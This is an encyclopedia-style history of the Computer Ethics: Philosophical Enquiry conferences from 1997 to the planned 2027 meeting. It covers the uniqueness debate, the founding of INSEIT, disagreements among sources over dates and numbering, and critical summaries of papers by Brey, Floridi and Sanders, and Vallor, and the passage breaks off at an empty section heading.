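# The Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE) conferences since 1997

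## The first meetings in Rotterdam and London, 1997–1999

Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE) is a series of academic conferences on the ethics of computing. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven started it at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 1997, and the next meeting is due in Turku, Finland, in May 2027. The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) has organised the series since 2001. *20 years of ETHICOMP* (Stahl and Ess, 2015) describes INSEIT's emphasis as mainly on philosophy and computer science within universities.

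### Computer ethics before CEPE

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* defines its subject as the branch of applied ethics that studies the social and ethical effects of information and communication technology. Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, treats "computer ethics", "information ethics" and "digital ethics" as names for the same field.

Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000) begins with Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who worked out many of the social consequences of automatic machines in the 1940s. Almost nobody followed his lead until the mid-1960s. In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics, noticed that cases often raised new considerations once a computer was involved, so he proposed a separate branch of applied ethics and called it "computer ethics". Deborah Johnson published the first major textbook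 in 1985.

By the mid-1990s computer ethics had courses, textbooks and, from 1995, a conference series, ETHICOMP, but its subject matter was unsettled. Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, called the field barely fifteen years old and admitted that nobody had yet assembled a core of issues that defined it. Rogerson and Bynum (1995), in *Cyberspace*, warned governments and companies that treating the computer revolution as merely technological would be a grave mistake.

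Most people used the definition given by the American philosopher James Moor. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he observed that computers give people new capabilities, and so new choices, for which rules of conduct are often missing or inadequate. He called this gap a "policy vacuum" and said the central task of computer ethics was to work out what the missing policies should be.

This is harder than it sounds, because the policy vacuum often has a conceptual muddle behind it. A legislature that wants to protect computer programs, for example, must first decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, which copyright covers; a process, which patents cover; or an algorithm, which perhaps nobody can own. Until it does, no existing rule clearly applies. By contrast, stealing an office computer raises no problem in computer ethics, because theft is already well understood and covered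 by law.

Moor also argued that computers produce so many of these gaps because they are "logically malleable", meaning that a programmer can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. They therefore spread everywhere and change the activities they were meant to assist. His example was the American presidential election of 1984, when television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. For Moor, this changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is.

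Another of Moor's arguments rests on the fact that users rarely see what a computer is doing, and a reader can accept this argument while doubting that there is any such revolution. Even an honest programmer of an airline reservation system has to decide which flights to list first. American Airlines promoted a reservation program, SABRE, that was biased towards its own flights, and a travel agent looking at the screen could not easily have detected the bias.

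None of this settles whether filling the vacuums takes new moral principles or only careful use of the old ones. This question, known as the uniqueness debate, was the main dispute about the nature of the field when CEPE began.

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revised version of his 1996 paper, Maner counts a moral problem as unique to computing if computers are essential to it, if it exploits a property that only they have, and if it would not have arisen, at least in its present form, without them. To test a problem such as the copying of software, he looks for a satisfactory analogy, meaning a case involving another kind of machine from which our moral intuitions carry over easily.

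Maner finds no satisfactory analogy for copying software. A copied file matches the original bit for bit, so the copier gets everything the owner has while the owner loses nothing. Shoplifting is different because the shop no longer has the goods. Photocopying is closer, but a photocopy is worse than its original, and copies of copies are worse still. An administrator at Brown University had reportedly described software piracy as ethically indistinguishable from theft. Maner replies that if copying a file destroyed the original, it would plainly be a different act. When no analogy fits, he concludes, people have to discover new values and formulate new principles.

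Johnson starts from the same fact about copying in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an excerpt from the 2001 edition of her textbook. She agrees that no earlier property dispute had involved anything with software's features, and that lawyers could not apply existing law to it mechanically. But people had argued about ownership for centuries, and they wanted to own programs for the usual reason, that programs were worth money. So she calls software ownership a new species of a familiar moral issue. She adds that it could hardly be otherwise, because we would not recognise a problem as moral if it had no connection to harm, privacy, property or any other notion we already have.

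Johnson and Maner both think software is new, but they disagree about what its newness demands. On this example, history favours Johnson. Lawmakers and courts extended copyright and patent law to cover programs, and nobody had to invent a theory of ethics first. Maner's test is also weakened by its requirement that the analogy involve a machine. A rival who memorises a secret recipe takes it without depriving the owner of it, but the case does not count because a recipe is not a machine. Maner could fall back on what he calls the weaker view, that computers transform some old issues so much that they deserve separate study, and Johnson would have little reason to object.

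Both sides of the debate used the printing press as an example. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist whose argument appears in course notes from the University of Cape Town, pointed out that printing changed society enormously, yet nobody developed a "printing press ethics". In a passage that Bynum quotes, Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska argued instead that Bentham and Kant built their theories in response to the printing press, and that computers would likewise produce a new ethics, this time a global one. Her argument depends on printing having at least partly caused Kant's moral philosophy, which is hard to establish.

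Moor stood somewhere in between. In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, his 1996 ETHICOMP keynote, he rejected what he called "Routine Ethics", the view that stealing a computer is like stealing a car and raises no further ethical questions. He also held that people share enough basic values to reason about computing across cultures, which leaves little need for a new morality.

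### Rotterdam, 1997

Van den Hoven's first conference took place at Erasmus University under the auspices of ACM SIGCAS, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on computers and society. Tavani's *Computer Ethics Bibliography* (1998) lists seventeen papers from the proceedings, which van den Hoven edited. Their titles suggest that the uniqueness debate was only one of several themes.

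Four of the seventeen papers concern privacy. Helen Nissenbaum asked whether we can protect privacy in public, and Herman Tavani wrote about how internet search engines affect it. Another four deal with virtual reality, online community and the self. Frans Birrer wrote about method, as did Terrell Ward Bynum and Petra Schubert in a joint paper. Philip Brey wrote about the politics of computer systems and the ethics of design. Artificial intelligence was already a minor topic. Anne Foerst wrote about humanoid robots, and John Weckert wrote about intelligent machines and professional responsibility.

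Records of the proceedings disagree on the publisher, year and page numbers. Tavani's bibliography, dated 9 February 1998, lists Erasmus University Press and 1997. Lancaster University's record for *Ethics and the computer* (1998), a chapter on obligation and hyperreality, lists Rotterdam University Press and 1998, with an ISBN. The chapter is almost certainly the paper that Tavani credits to Lucas Introna under a slightly different title, but it is on pages 180–190 instead of 136–146. Gotterbarn and Rogerson's paper also moved, from page 103 to page 151 in later citations. Most likely, a first version was circulating by early 1998 and a longer book followed that year. This would also explain why scholars cite the same paper under either date.

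Of the Rotterdam papers, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (1997), in *Computer Ethics*, bears most directly on the field's foundations. They argue that "computer ethics is unique" can express several different claims. On the evolutionary reading, computers have changed the moral situation so much that applying traditional ethics to it again takes hard work. This is a claim about particular decisions. On the revolutionary reading, the old principles no longer guide us at all, which is a claim about the method of moral reasoning. Moor's view counts as evolutionary because a policy vacuum is a situation where people have not yet found the right analogies, whereas Górniak-Kocikowska's is revolutionary because she thinks no such analogies exist.

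They then go through a dozen positions to show how many different views the same words can cover. Their oddest case is Donn Parker, an early writer on computer crime. In 1977 Parker asked professionals from various fields to judge 47 short scenarios, and found much disagreement even after long discussion. In one scenario, a police clerk gives a company the arrest records of new employees as a favour. Maner reports that nine of the 33 people who analysed it saw no ethical issue. Parker concluded that there was no such subject as computer ethics. Gotterbarn and Rogerson answer that he had ignored the many scenarios on which people agreed, and that a subject with grey areas can still have clear ones.

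They take the revolutionary reading seriously mainly because of its consequences. If utilitarianism and Kant are irrelevant to computing and no replacement exists yet, then for now nobody can say on good philosophical grounds that a programmer has done wrong.

Górniak-Kocikowska argues that Kantian ethics cannot apply to a global technology because it developed in the West and not everyone in the world accepts it. Gotterbarn and Rogerson reply that a principle can apply to people who do not accept it. They also object that Maner shows at most that some situations are new, and gives no argument that new situations require new principles. They conclude that computer ethics is unique only in a limited sense, because some of the decisions are new but nobody has shown that the fundamental principles have to be.

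The paper supports the conclusion that the revolutionary view is unproven, but it does not rule out a better argument for that view. Tavani later went further in an essay on the same claim, rejecting assumptions he found on both sides. He thought the problems deserved attention whether or not they were unique.

### London and the new journal

The second conference met at the London School of Economics in December 1998. The date and place come from *The Making of an Association*, INSEIT's account of its origins, which mentions the meeting because van den Hoven, Johnson and a few others proposed the society that became INSEIT there. The account names no papers from the conference.

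By then a journal was also in preparation. Moor had chaired a conference, The Tangled Web, at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1998. There the founders of *Ethics and Information Technology* met a representative of the publisher Kluwer and made their plans more definite. INSEIT dates this meeting to 1998 but a paragraph later calls it "that meeting in 1999". The earlier year is much more likely, since the editors were already circulating the first issue's editorial by email in June 1999.

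Van den Hoven, Introna, Johnson and Nissenbaum signed that editorial, which Tripathi (2000), in *ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, reposted to a mailing list for humanities scholars. They wrote that many journals dealt with information technology but none explicitly addressed its ethical and value dimensions, and that moral philosophers had much to say about the technology but had not been adequately heard. They also asked why information technology needed a journal of this kind when nobody had needed one for the ethics of microwaves or washing machines. In response, they described the uniqueness debate without taking a side and offered the journal as a place to continue it.

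In the first issue, Luciano Floridi proposed a new foundation, an "information ethics" on which anything that exists as information has some moral worth and some claim to persist. Bernard Gert instead argued that people already agree on most everyday moral questions and that this common morality can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct even in computing. His test case was copying software for a friend. Moor built on Gert's system to give a method for filling policy vacuums. Hubert Dreyfus criticized the internet as a place to teach, arguing that it encourages anonymity without commitment, while Kathleen Wallace defended anonymity despite its risks.

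Many of the people involved in the journal had also taken part in the Rotterdam meeting. Introna, Nissenbaum and Brey had all contributed papers there. Brey wrote on virtual reality for the journal's first issue, and Tavani became its book review editor.

### The meetings and the conflicts in the record

The table lists every CEPE meeting, including the one planned for 2027. The numbers simply count the meetings. ETHICOMP and the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) each appear twice as partners. A dash means no exact date or partner is on record here.

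| No. | Year | Place | Date | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1997 | Erasmus University Rotterdam | – | ACM SIGCAS |
| 2 | 1998 | London School of Economics | December | – |
| 3 | 2000 | Dartmouth College, New Hampshire | July | – |
| 4 | 2001 | Lancaster University | – | – |
| 5 | 2003 | Boston College | June | – |
| 6 | 2005 | University of Twente | 17–19 July | – |
| 7 | 2007 | University of San Diego | – | – |
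| 8 | 2009 | Corfu | June | – |
| 9 | 2011 | Milwaukee | 31 May–3 June | – |
| 10 | 2013 | Autónoma University, Lisbon | 1–3 July | – |
| 11 | 2014 | Paris | – | ETHICOMP |
| 12 | 2015 | University of Delaware | 22–25 June | IACAP |
| 13 | 2017 | Polytechnic of Turin | June | ETHICOMP |
| 14 | 2019 | Old Dominion University, Norfolk, Virginia | 28–30 May | – |
| 15 | 2021 | Hamburg (online) | 5–9 July | IACAP |
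| 16 | 2023 | Illinois Institute of Technology, Chicago | 16–18 May | – |
| 17 | 2025 | Rome | – | – |
| 18 | 2027 | Turku (planned) | May | – |

Most of the entries from 2003 to 2023 are based on INSEIT's official list, *CEPE Conferences*. INSEIT's 2008 newsletter gives the month of the Corfu meeting, PhilEvents' *CFP* for a special issue on ETHICOMP documents the 2014 partnership, and ISPR's *Call* (2014) covers the Delaware meeting. The official list is a poor guide to the early years because it begins in 2000 and omits Rotterdam, London and Lancaster.

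The proceedings confirm the Rotterdam meeting, and the organisers date the first event to 1997 in the PhilEvents call for papers for the 2019 meeting. The society's own history supports the London meeting. The Lancaster meeting is the least certain of the three because the evidence for it is a book, *Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiries*, which Introna and Antonio Marturano edited and Lancaster University published in 2001. The record for *the risks of epidemiological data mining* (2001) lists the paper in that volume.

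The official numbering is consistent with five meetings before 2005, at Rotterdam, London, Dartmouth, Lancaster and Boston. INSEIT's full title for the 2005 conference at Twente includes the word "Sixth", and INSEIT calls the 2007 and 2009 conferences the seventh and eighth. Without Lancaster, Twente would be the fifth. The official list has only two entries before 2005, which would make Twente the third.

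INSEIT's list places the 2000 conference at Boston College on 25–27 June, but its history page places it at Dartmouth in July. Dartmouth is correct, since citations of the CEPE 2000 proceedings also give Dartmouth College, with the dates 14–16 July. The error probably comes from the next entry on the list, which has the 2003 conference at Boston College on 28 June only. Together, the two entries cover four consecutive dates at the same college, so it looks as if someone split the 2003 meeting and assigned its first three days to 2000.

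INSEIT made a simpler mistake with the Norfolk conference, listing it as "CEPE 2019, May 2017" directly below the entry for Turin, which was held in 2017. The call on PhilEvents gives the dates as 28–30 May 2019.

The numbering also went wrong later. In *CEPE Conference*, a mailing-list announcement, Michael calls the 2013 Lisbon meeting the eleventh, but if Corfu was the eighth, Lisbon was the tenth.

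Sources disagree about how often CEPE meets and what its name is. INSEIT says it meets about every 24 months, alternating between Europe and the United States. That describes 2003 to 2013 well, but the Rotterdam and London meetings were a year apart and both in Europe, and the series met every year from 2013 to 2015. Stahl and Ess, writing in 2015, call it annual and give its name as "Computer Ethics: Professional Enquiry". They may have taken the name from the organisers, since the call for the 2015 meeting that ISPR carried has "Professional Enquiries" in its heading.

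## The founding of a society and the meetings from Dartmouth to Milwaukee, 2000–2011

### A society behind the series

When van den Hoven, Johnson and a few colleagues proposed a new society in London in December 1998, they set the next conference, at Dartmouth College in July 2000, as the deadline for a charter and an official name. INSEIT dates Johnson's call for the new association to 25 January 2000. Everyone at the Dartmouth conference could vote on the resolution to form the society, and it passed. Tavani announced the result in the December issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, and INSEIT formally began on 1 January 2001, with Johnson as its first president. In February she appointed Tavani and Richard Spinello of Boston College as co-directors.

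Until then, each meeting had depended on whoever was willing to hold it. Under INSEIT's *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology*, members pay dues and elect a president and five board members. In 2008 membership cost $60 a year, or $25 for students. The elected officers and an appointed executive director choose one or more directors for each conference, at least one of whom must work at the host institution. Each meeting therefore had a local organiser and a committee that continued after the meeting ended.

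The bylaws require the society to meet at least once every two years, either at CEPE or at any other conference its officers think suitable, so they do not guarantee that CEPE will take place. In 2008, for instance, the society planned to meet at ETHICOMP in Italy.

INSEIT found most of its hosts among its own people, so the series still relied on individuals but now had a standing group of them to draw on. The 2003 meeting was held at Spinello's university and the 2005 meeting at Philip Brey's, the University of Twente. Elizabeth Buchanan, who became a co-director in 2006, worked at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, where CEPE met in 2011. Maria Bottis organised the Corfu meeting and became a co-director in 2014.

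### The papers from Dartmouth

Johnson, Moor and Tavani chaired the Dartmouth conference, held in cooperation with ACM SIGCAS, and edited its proceedings, which include Marturano (2000), *Technology and the future of computer ethics*. They then introduced two journal issues under the conference's name.

One was the December 2000 issue of *Computers and Society*. dblp's *SIGCAS Computers and Society, Volume 30* lists their introduction, followed by papers from Brey on "disclosive" computer ethics, Alison Adam on gender, Spinello on linking to other people's websites, Introna on workplace surveillance, and David Baumer and two co-authors on the privacy of medical records. The other was the first 2001 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. Its papers cover whether computer code counts as speech, internet filtering, access providers' liability, and "artificial evil".

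The paper on artificial evil certainly came from Dartmouth, because its authors acknowledge presenting it there and cite a first draft on pages 142–156 of the proceedings. The others probably did too, given the introductions that precede them, but editors sometimes add outside work to a conference issue.

Brey's paper on disclosive ethics develops work from the 1998 London meeting, citing papers presented there by Introna and Nissenbaum on the politics of search engines and by J. Blanchette on cryptology. The paper on artificial evil builds on a talk at the same meeting in which Luciano Floridi asked whether information has moral worth in itself.

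### Brey on values hidden in software

Brey (2000), in *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, begins by describing how he thinks most applied ethicists work. They pick a practice that is already controversial, such as hacking or software theft, clarify the concepts and facts involved, and apply moral principles to reach a verdict.

Brey thinks this routine has two blind spots. People do not argue about practices they have not noticed, so these go unstudied even when they do harm. Most internet users at the time, for example, did not know how others could monitor them online. Those who follow the routine also treat the computer as a neutral tool and judge only what people do with it.

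Search engines illustrate both problems. Introna and Nissenbaum had argued that search algorithms often discriminate between sites, which threatens the idea of the web as a public space where everyone has an equal chance to be heard. Search engines appear only to help people find things, and the bias is part of their design, so it occurs even when nobody misuses them.

Brey's alternative is "disclosive" because it aims to reveal such hidden values. A researcher asks whether any features of a system tend to undermine or support a particular moral value. A loose, everyday definition of the value is enough at this stage. For example, a researcher might define privacy as people's control over information about themselves, and find that search engines weaken it. Philosophers then apply theories of privacy, improve them where they fall short, and work out what designers and legislators should do.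 Ideally, computer scientists and social scientists would take part in the initial study, since it requires knowledge of how the system works and how people use it.

He has two reasons for postponing theory. If a study starts from a particular theory of privacy, anyone who rejects that theory can dismiss the findings. A theory can also influence what the researcher observes.

Brey proposes testing systems against four values that almost everyone accepts:

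- **Justice** means that nobody should be advantaged or disadvantaged unfairly, especially in basic goods such as rights, opportunities and income.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to form one's own goals and act on them. Software can reduce it by constraining its users or making them dependent on the people who run the system.
- **Democracy** requires that everyone can influence political decisions, so researchers should ask who controls information.
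- **Privacy** covers both freedom from observation and control over personal information. Many people count it as part of autonomy, but Brey treats it separately because computers affect it so much.

Brey admits that researchers must already know what is morally important before they can reveal it in a system, but he argues that common-sense values are enough for this and that a precise moral evaluation can wait.

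This reply works well for privacy. Most people can agree that a program exposes personal information before they agree on a theory of why that matters. The reply works less well for justice, because any ranking puts some sites first and others last, so showing that a search engine treats sites unequally does not show that it treats them unfairly. Brey's everyday definition of justice cannot settle whether the treatment is unfair, because the definition itself contains the word "unfairly". He could answer that the initial study only has to flag a possible problem, but by that standard it would flag every search engine. Researchers studying search engines therefore need a theory of fair ranking earlier than Brey would like.

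Brey also quotes Moor's account of policy vacuums as typical of the mainstream, because Moor asked how people should use computers. This is a little unfair, since Moor's example of the airline reservation system that favoured its owner's flights was a disclosive study, though he didn't call it one.

### Floridi and Sanders on artificial evil

Philosophers have traditionally called war and torture "moral evil", because people are responsible for them, and earthquakes and floods "natural evil", because nobody is. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, point out that technology keeps turning natural evils into moral ones. If anyone died of smallpox in the future, for instance, people would be to blame, because they can now prevent it.

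They argue that computers also produce harms that fit neither category. To show this, they classify agents, meaning anything that brings about a change, by whether people made them and whether they control their own behaviour. The examples in the table are theirs.

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | a person, an animal | a software virus, a robot |
| **Not autonomous** | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, pollution |

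Artificial evil is any evil that an artificial agent produces. The main objection is that this is just moral evil under a new name, since people made the agent. Floridi and Sanders concede the point for artificial agents that are not autonomous. For example, pollution depends directly on what people do, so people are accountable for it.

Floridi and Sanders instead compare autonomous software to a child. Parents may deserve some blame for what a child does, but the child's wrongs are not normally theirs. Some programs choose at random and others adapt with experience, so their programmers no longer determine what the programs do. They add that someone who gives other people a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions those people make by tossing it.

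They hold that an action is evil because of the damage it does to whatever it affects, so there can be evil without a culprit. They do not conclude that the program is responsible, and they compare artificial agents to pets, which can cause great harm but are not morally responsible for it.

The comparison with children is weak, because parents do not design their children or sell them. If a company releases software knowing that it will behave unpredictably, we can blame the company for taking the risk even if it could not foresee the particular harm. The comparison with a coin is weak too, because most people would blame a hospital that chose treatments by tossing one.

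The paper's opening examples do not support its argument either. In one, a patient dies because traffic delays the ambulance, but traffic belongs to the group for which the authors accept that artificial evil reduces to moral evil. In the other, a monitor reboots during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs. It is hard to see what makes that monitor autonomous, or why nobody was responsible for testing it.

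Floridi and Sanders also make the stronger claim that artificial agents can be victims of evil as well as sources of it. Since software feels nothing, they need a measure of damage that does not depend on pain. They define the state of cyberspace as the values of all its data, including programs. They then rank these states from better to worse and call the ranking an "entropy structure". They count an action as evil if it can turn at least one state into a worse one, and as good otherwise.

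They accept that the ranking depends on human judgement. A virus that deletes useful files makes things worse, while a routine that deletes inaccessible data makes things better. The mathematics can therefore be used to check whether an action is evil under a given ranking, but not whether the ranking is right. The definition is also very strict. If a bug makes a program do damage in one rare situation, running that program counts as evil, however useful it is otherwise.

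Rafael Capurro, who founded the International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE), objected to the theory behind this work, Floridi's information ethics. In an abstract for an ICIE symposium, he argued that Floridi's ontology "remains ontic". The term is Heidegger's, and it means roughly that Floridi describes existing things as information without asking why people in a digital age have come to understand existence that way. The objection casts doubt on whether information is a neutral starting point for ethics, though it does not refute any particular verdict about software.

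Floridi and Sanders used artificial evil to take a position in the uniqueness debate. They thought none of Maner's cases was indisputably unique. But they thought Johnson's approach, which extends familiar moral ideas to new cases, would have missed artificial evil, because standard theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics focus on responsible agents. They concluded that computer ethics should have its own general theory alongside the standard ones.

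Their description of utilitarianism is doubtful, because utilitarians count suffering whether or not anyone is to blame for it. A utilitarian would reject only the idea that someone can wrong a piece of software that feels nothing. That idea is also the hardest part of the theory to accept.

### Lancaster and Boston

The first conference after INSEIT's founding took place at Lancaster University. ICIE's *Events of interest (1998-2015)* gives the dates as 14–16 December 2001, which removes most of the doubt about whether it was held. Introna and Marturano must have prepared the proceedings before the conference or very soon afterwards, because library records date the book to 2001.

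The theme of the 2001 Lancaster meeting was probably "Information technologies and the body", which is the title of the proceedings in the record for *The future of Humankind in the era of human and computer hybridisation*. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui later published an article with almost the same title as that paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The only other Lancaster paper on record, *the risks of epidemiological data mining*, also fits the theme, since epidemiology deals with people's health.

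CEPE next met at Boston College on 25–27 June 2003, with the theme "Computer Ethics in the Post-September 11 World". The Sixth Annual Ethics and Technology Conference, on intellectual property, took place there on the same days. INSEIT co-sponsors that series too, according to the Philosophy Documentation Center's *International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT)*. The proceedings of both conferences appeared in one volume, Grodzinsky, Spinello and Tavani (2003), *Proceedings for CEPE 2003 and Sixth Annual Ethics and Technology Conferences*.

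In December the same three editors introduced an issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* under the conference's theme. Some articles dealt with the aftermath of the attacks, such as *Post-September 11* (2003), on computers, ethics and war. Others had little to do with terrorism. The journal published a five-page article on the reliability of information on the internet, almost certainly a shortened version of *reliability of information* (2003), which takes up twelve pages of the conference proceedings. In the same issue, Kenneth Himma took up the old debate over whether computer ethics has to be unique to count as an independent discipline.

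### Twente and the case for judging technology early

The sixth conference met at the University of Twente in the Netherlands in July 2005, with 48 papers. Its theme was "Ethics of New Information Technology". Brey, Floridi and Frances Grodzinsky, who was on the board of INSEIT by 2008, edited the journal issue of selected papers.

Brey, Floridi and Grodzinsky argued in their *Editorial introduction* (2005) that information technology was moving beyond mainframes, PCs and networked computers. Mobile and wireless devices were spreading, and engineers were starting to build computers into everyday surroundings. People were finding new uses for information technology in medicine, education, entertainment and the fight against crime and terrorism. The editors also expected a revolution in nanotechnology and its convergence with biotechnology and computing. They wanted ethicists to study these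 developments even before their consequences became visible.

Their argument depends on how far a technology has developed when ethicists begin to examine it. Some technologies are entrenched, meaning that a community has accepted them and they have already affected society. Others exist but are somewhat unproven, and only early adopters use them. The rest are in development or only anticipated, and could take several forms. Ethicists have more room to consider how people should design a technology while it is taking shape, but once it is entrenched, they are mostly left with questions about how people should use it.

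This adds a point about timing to Brey's argument from 2000. If designs contain hidden values, the best time to look for them is before much has been built on the design. For example, a search engine's method of ranking sites is easier to change before thousands of businesses depend on it.

The editors concede that ethicists who study a technology before it is fully formed have to be more speculative, working with plausible scenarios instead of observed effects. It is hard to decide which scenarios are plausible, and the editors give no test for this. Of the technologies on their own list, mobile computing changed daily life at least as much as they expected, but the nanotechnology revolution has had nothing like the same effect. Anyone who divided their attention equally between the two in 2005 would have spent much of it on problems that did not arise.

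The editors' conclusion still holds, because they ask only for more resources for anticipatory work and do not want it to replace the study of technologies already in use. A wrong guess wastes some philosophers' time, while a design flaw that nobody looked for can last for decades. The objection is stronger against laws based on early guesses, because a law is harder to withdraw than a journal article. The issue included both kinds of work that such a programme needs, with studies of nanotechnology, artificial life, intelligent agents and "ambient intelligence" alongside papers on how to do ethics for emerging technologies.

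### San Diego, Corfu and Milwaukee

The Values Institute hosted the 2007 conference at the University of San Diego on 12–14 July. The following year, INSEIT's board started two programmes that kept the society active between conferences.

The Fellows programme began in July 2008 and paired younger scholars with senior ones. INSEIT paid a stipend to both and expected them to work towards a publication. The first four fellows were two master's students from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the doctoral student Mariarosaria Taddeo and the postdoctoral researcher Antonino Vaccaro. Their mentors were Brey, Floridi and Keith Miller.

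One of the master's students studied online privacy. The other asked how technology could improve informed consent in internet research, and whether computing students learn that their designs affect the people being studied, a question close to Brey's own work. Taddeo examined what trust means in distributed computer systems, and Vaccaro asked whether there are ethical grounds for net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all internet traffic alike. INSEIT was still selecting fellows for 2024–2025.

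The board also created the INSEIT/Joseph Weizenbaum Award in Information and Computer Ethics. Weizenbaum, who had died in March 2008, was an MIT computer scientist whose book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) helped shape the field. The award goes every two years to someone who has made a significant contribution through research, service and vision. The conferences were also held every two years, and the board planned to present the first award at Corfu in June 2009. Floridi won it for 2012–2013.

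The Corfu conference took place on 27–29 June 2009 at the Ionian University, which now gives INSEIT its institutional support. Under the call for papers, authors had to submit an abstract of 1,200 to 1,400 words by 10 November 2008. Referees' decisions were due by the end of January, and full papers by 29 April. Papers on all areas of computer ethics were welcome, particularly from ethicists in other applied fields and from computer scientists who could combine technical knowledge with ethical analysis. Brey had asked for much the same mixture in 2000. Bottis scheduled a seminar on information law for the days just before the conference and invited everyone to both.

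The ninth conference met at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee in 2011. Four of its papers appeared in *Computers and Society*, which had published the Dartmouth issue eleven years earlier. The introduction to the papers emphasizes how diverse the field had become and encourages readers to think about trust, accountability, anonymity and human rights.

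## Joint conferences and new ways of publishing, 2013–2019

### Lisbon, 2013

The tenth conference took place at the Autónoma University of Lisbon on 1–3 July 2013, with the theme "Ambiguous Technologies". The organisers thought information technology was changing even what people regard as natural in human beings, partly for the better and partly in harmful ways nobody intended.

They also tried to bring in people who did not usually talk to each other. In the announcement Michael posted, they promised doctoral students about ten minutes each with senior scholars. They also planned a workshop where companies would discuss the ethical problems of their own products, with ETHICOMP's co-founder Simon Rogerson as keynote speaker. The Society for Philosophy and Technology met in Lisbon over the next three days, and CEPE's *Deadline extended* offered a discount to anyone attending both conferences.

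*Information Societies, Ethical Enquiries* (Taddeo and Buchanan 2015) introduces six of the Lisbon papers in a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology*. Three are about government and law: a critique of stakeholder theory as a basis for democratic governance, a paper on regulating the semantic web (a web whose data computers can interpret), and one on how the sources of law are changing. Two are about trust, one as it relates to machine ethics and the other to automated deception. The sixth is Shannon Vallor's paper on "moral deskilling", which has drawn several replies.

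### Vallor on moral deskilling

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. In 1974 Harry Braverman argued that industrial employers had moved the knowledge of craftsmen into machinery and management, which left most workers with less skill and less power. Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara University, asked whether technology could similarly reduce people's moral abilities.

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. In a companion paper, *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she uses honesty as an example. People begin by telling the truth under the guidance of someone who is already honest. With practice they develop the moral skill of knowing whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. The virtue requires this skill, though someone can have the skill without the virtue, for instance by being honest only when it benefits them.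 A technology that takes away the practice therefore threatens the virtue as well as the skill, even in people who want to be good.

Her 2015 paper applies this to robot carers, an example that *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out in detail. A good nurse has to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, and nurses learn the second part only by looking after patients. If robots take over the conversation and physical contact, people lose the chance to learn this moral skill, but if robots take over only the tasks that exhaust carers, the carers have more time to practise it with their patients. Vallor thought that market and cultural forces were not pushing towards the better outcome, and that achieving it might take active intervention.

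The argument matters most for autonomous weapons, because it casts doubt on a standard safeguard: having a human supervise the weapon and step in if necessary. Vallor replies that supervisors should have more experience and practical wisdom than whatever they supervise. If machines do most of the fighting, future supervisors will not have that experience, and she does not think they could get it in a classroom or a simulator.

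Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that this treats military virtue as entirely separate from ordinary virtue. If courage in war is just one form of courage, a decent person who has never fought still knows a good deal that helps in judging it. Hovd adds that if only people with experience of war could judge it, a civilian legislature would have no right to oversee an army.

Vallor and Hovd both discuss Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing American soldiers and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Vallor uses him as an example of military virtue. Hovd points out that Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. One biography cannot show whether his upbringing or his training mattered more. Still, the point about civilian oversight shows that Vallor's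 claim about classrooms and simulators is too strong.

Hovd's objection is weaker against Vallor's argument as a whole. It works if machines take over one activity, such as fighting, while people still practise courage and compassion elsewhere. But Vallor was also writing about care and new media, and if machines take over a large part of all these activities, people have fewer opportunities to practise those virtues.

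Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in institutions. Drones reduced the money, staff and political risk involved in air strikes, which made more strikes possible. American officials defended each strike as similar to earlier, lawful ones, but ignored what it was like to live with armed aircraft always overhead. A drone operator whose character had not changed could fail to notice that the moral question had changed. This is compatible with Vallor's account, but it requires a different remedy, since more practice would not help operators see the scale of the whole campaign.

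*Rituals and Machines* accepts Vallor's worry but objects to treating it as a problem for individuals. Some people fear, for example, that children become rude because voice assistants obey them however they speak. The paper argues that telling families to choose devices more carefully puts too much blame on them, and that designers have only limited control over how people live. It draws on the Confucian idea of *li*, the shared rituals and manners through which a community teaches people how to treat each other, and proposes extending *li* to machines.

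There is still little evidence on how much moral deskilling happens. Vallor herself wrote that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature was mostly conceptual and cited one classroom study with a modest effect.

The hopeful half of Vallor's argument has its own difficulty. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people have good reason to delegate first to whichever system frees up most of their judgement for other things. But then they hand over the same task every time and lose that skill. The paper offers no sure way to prevent this, though it suggests that people who pay attention to their own character may notice the loss.

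### Three shared conferences

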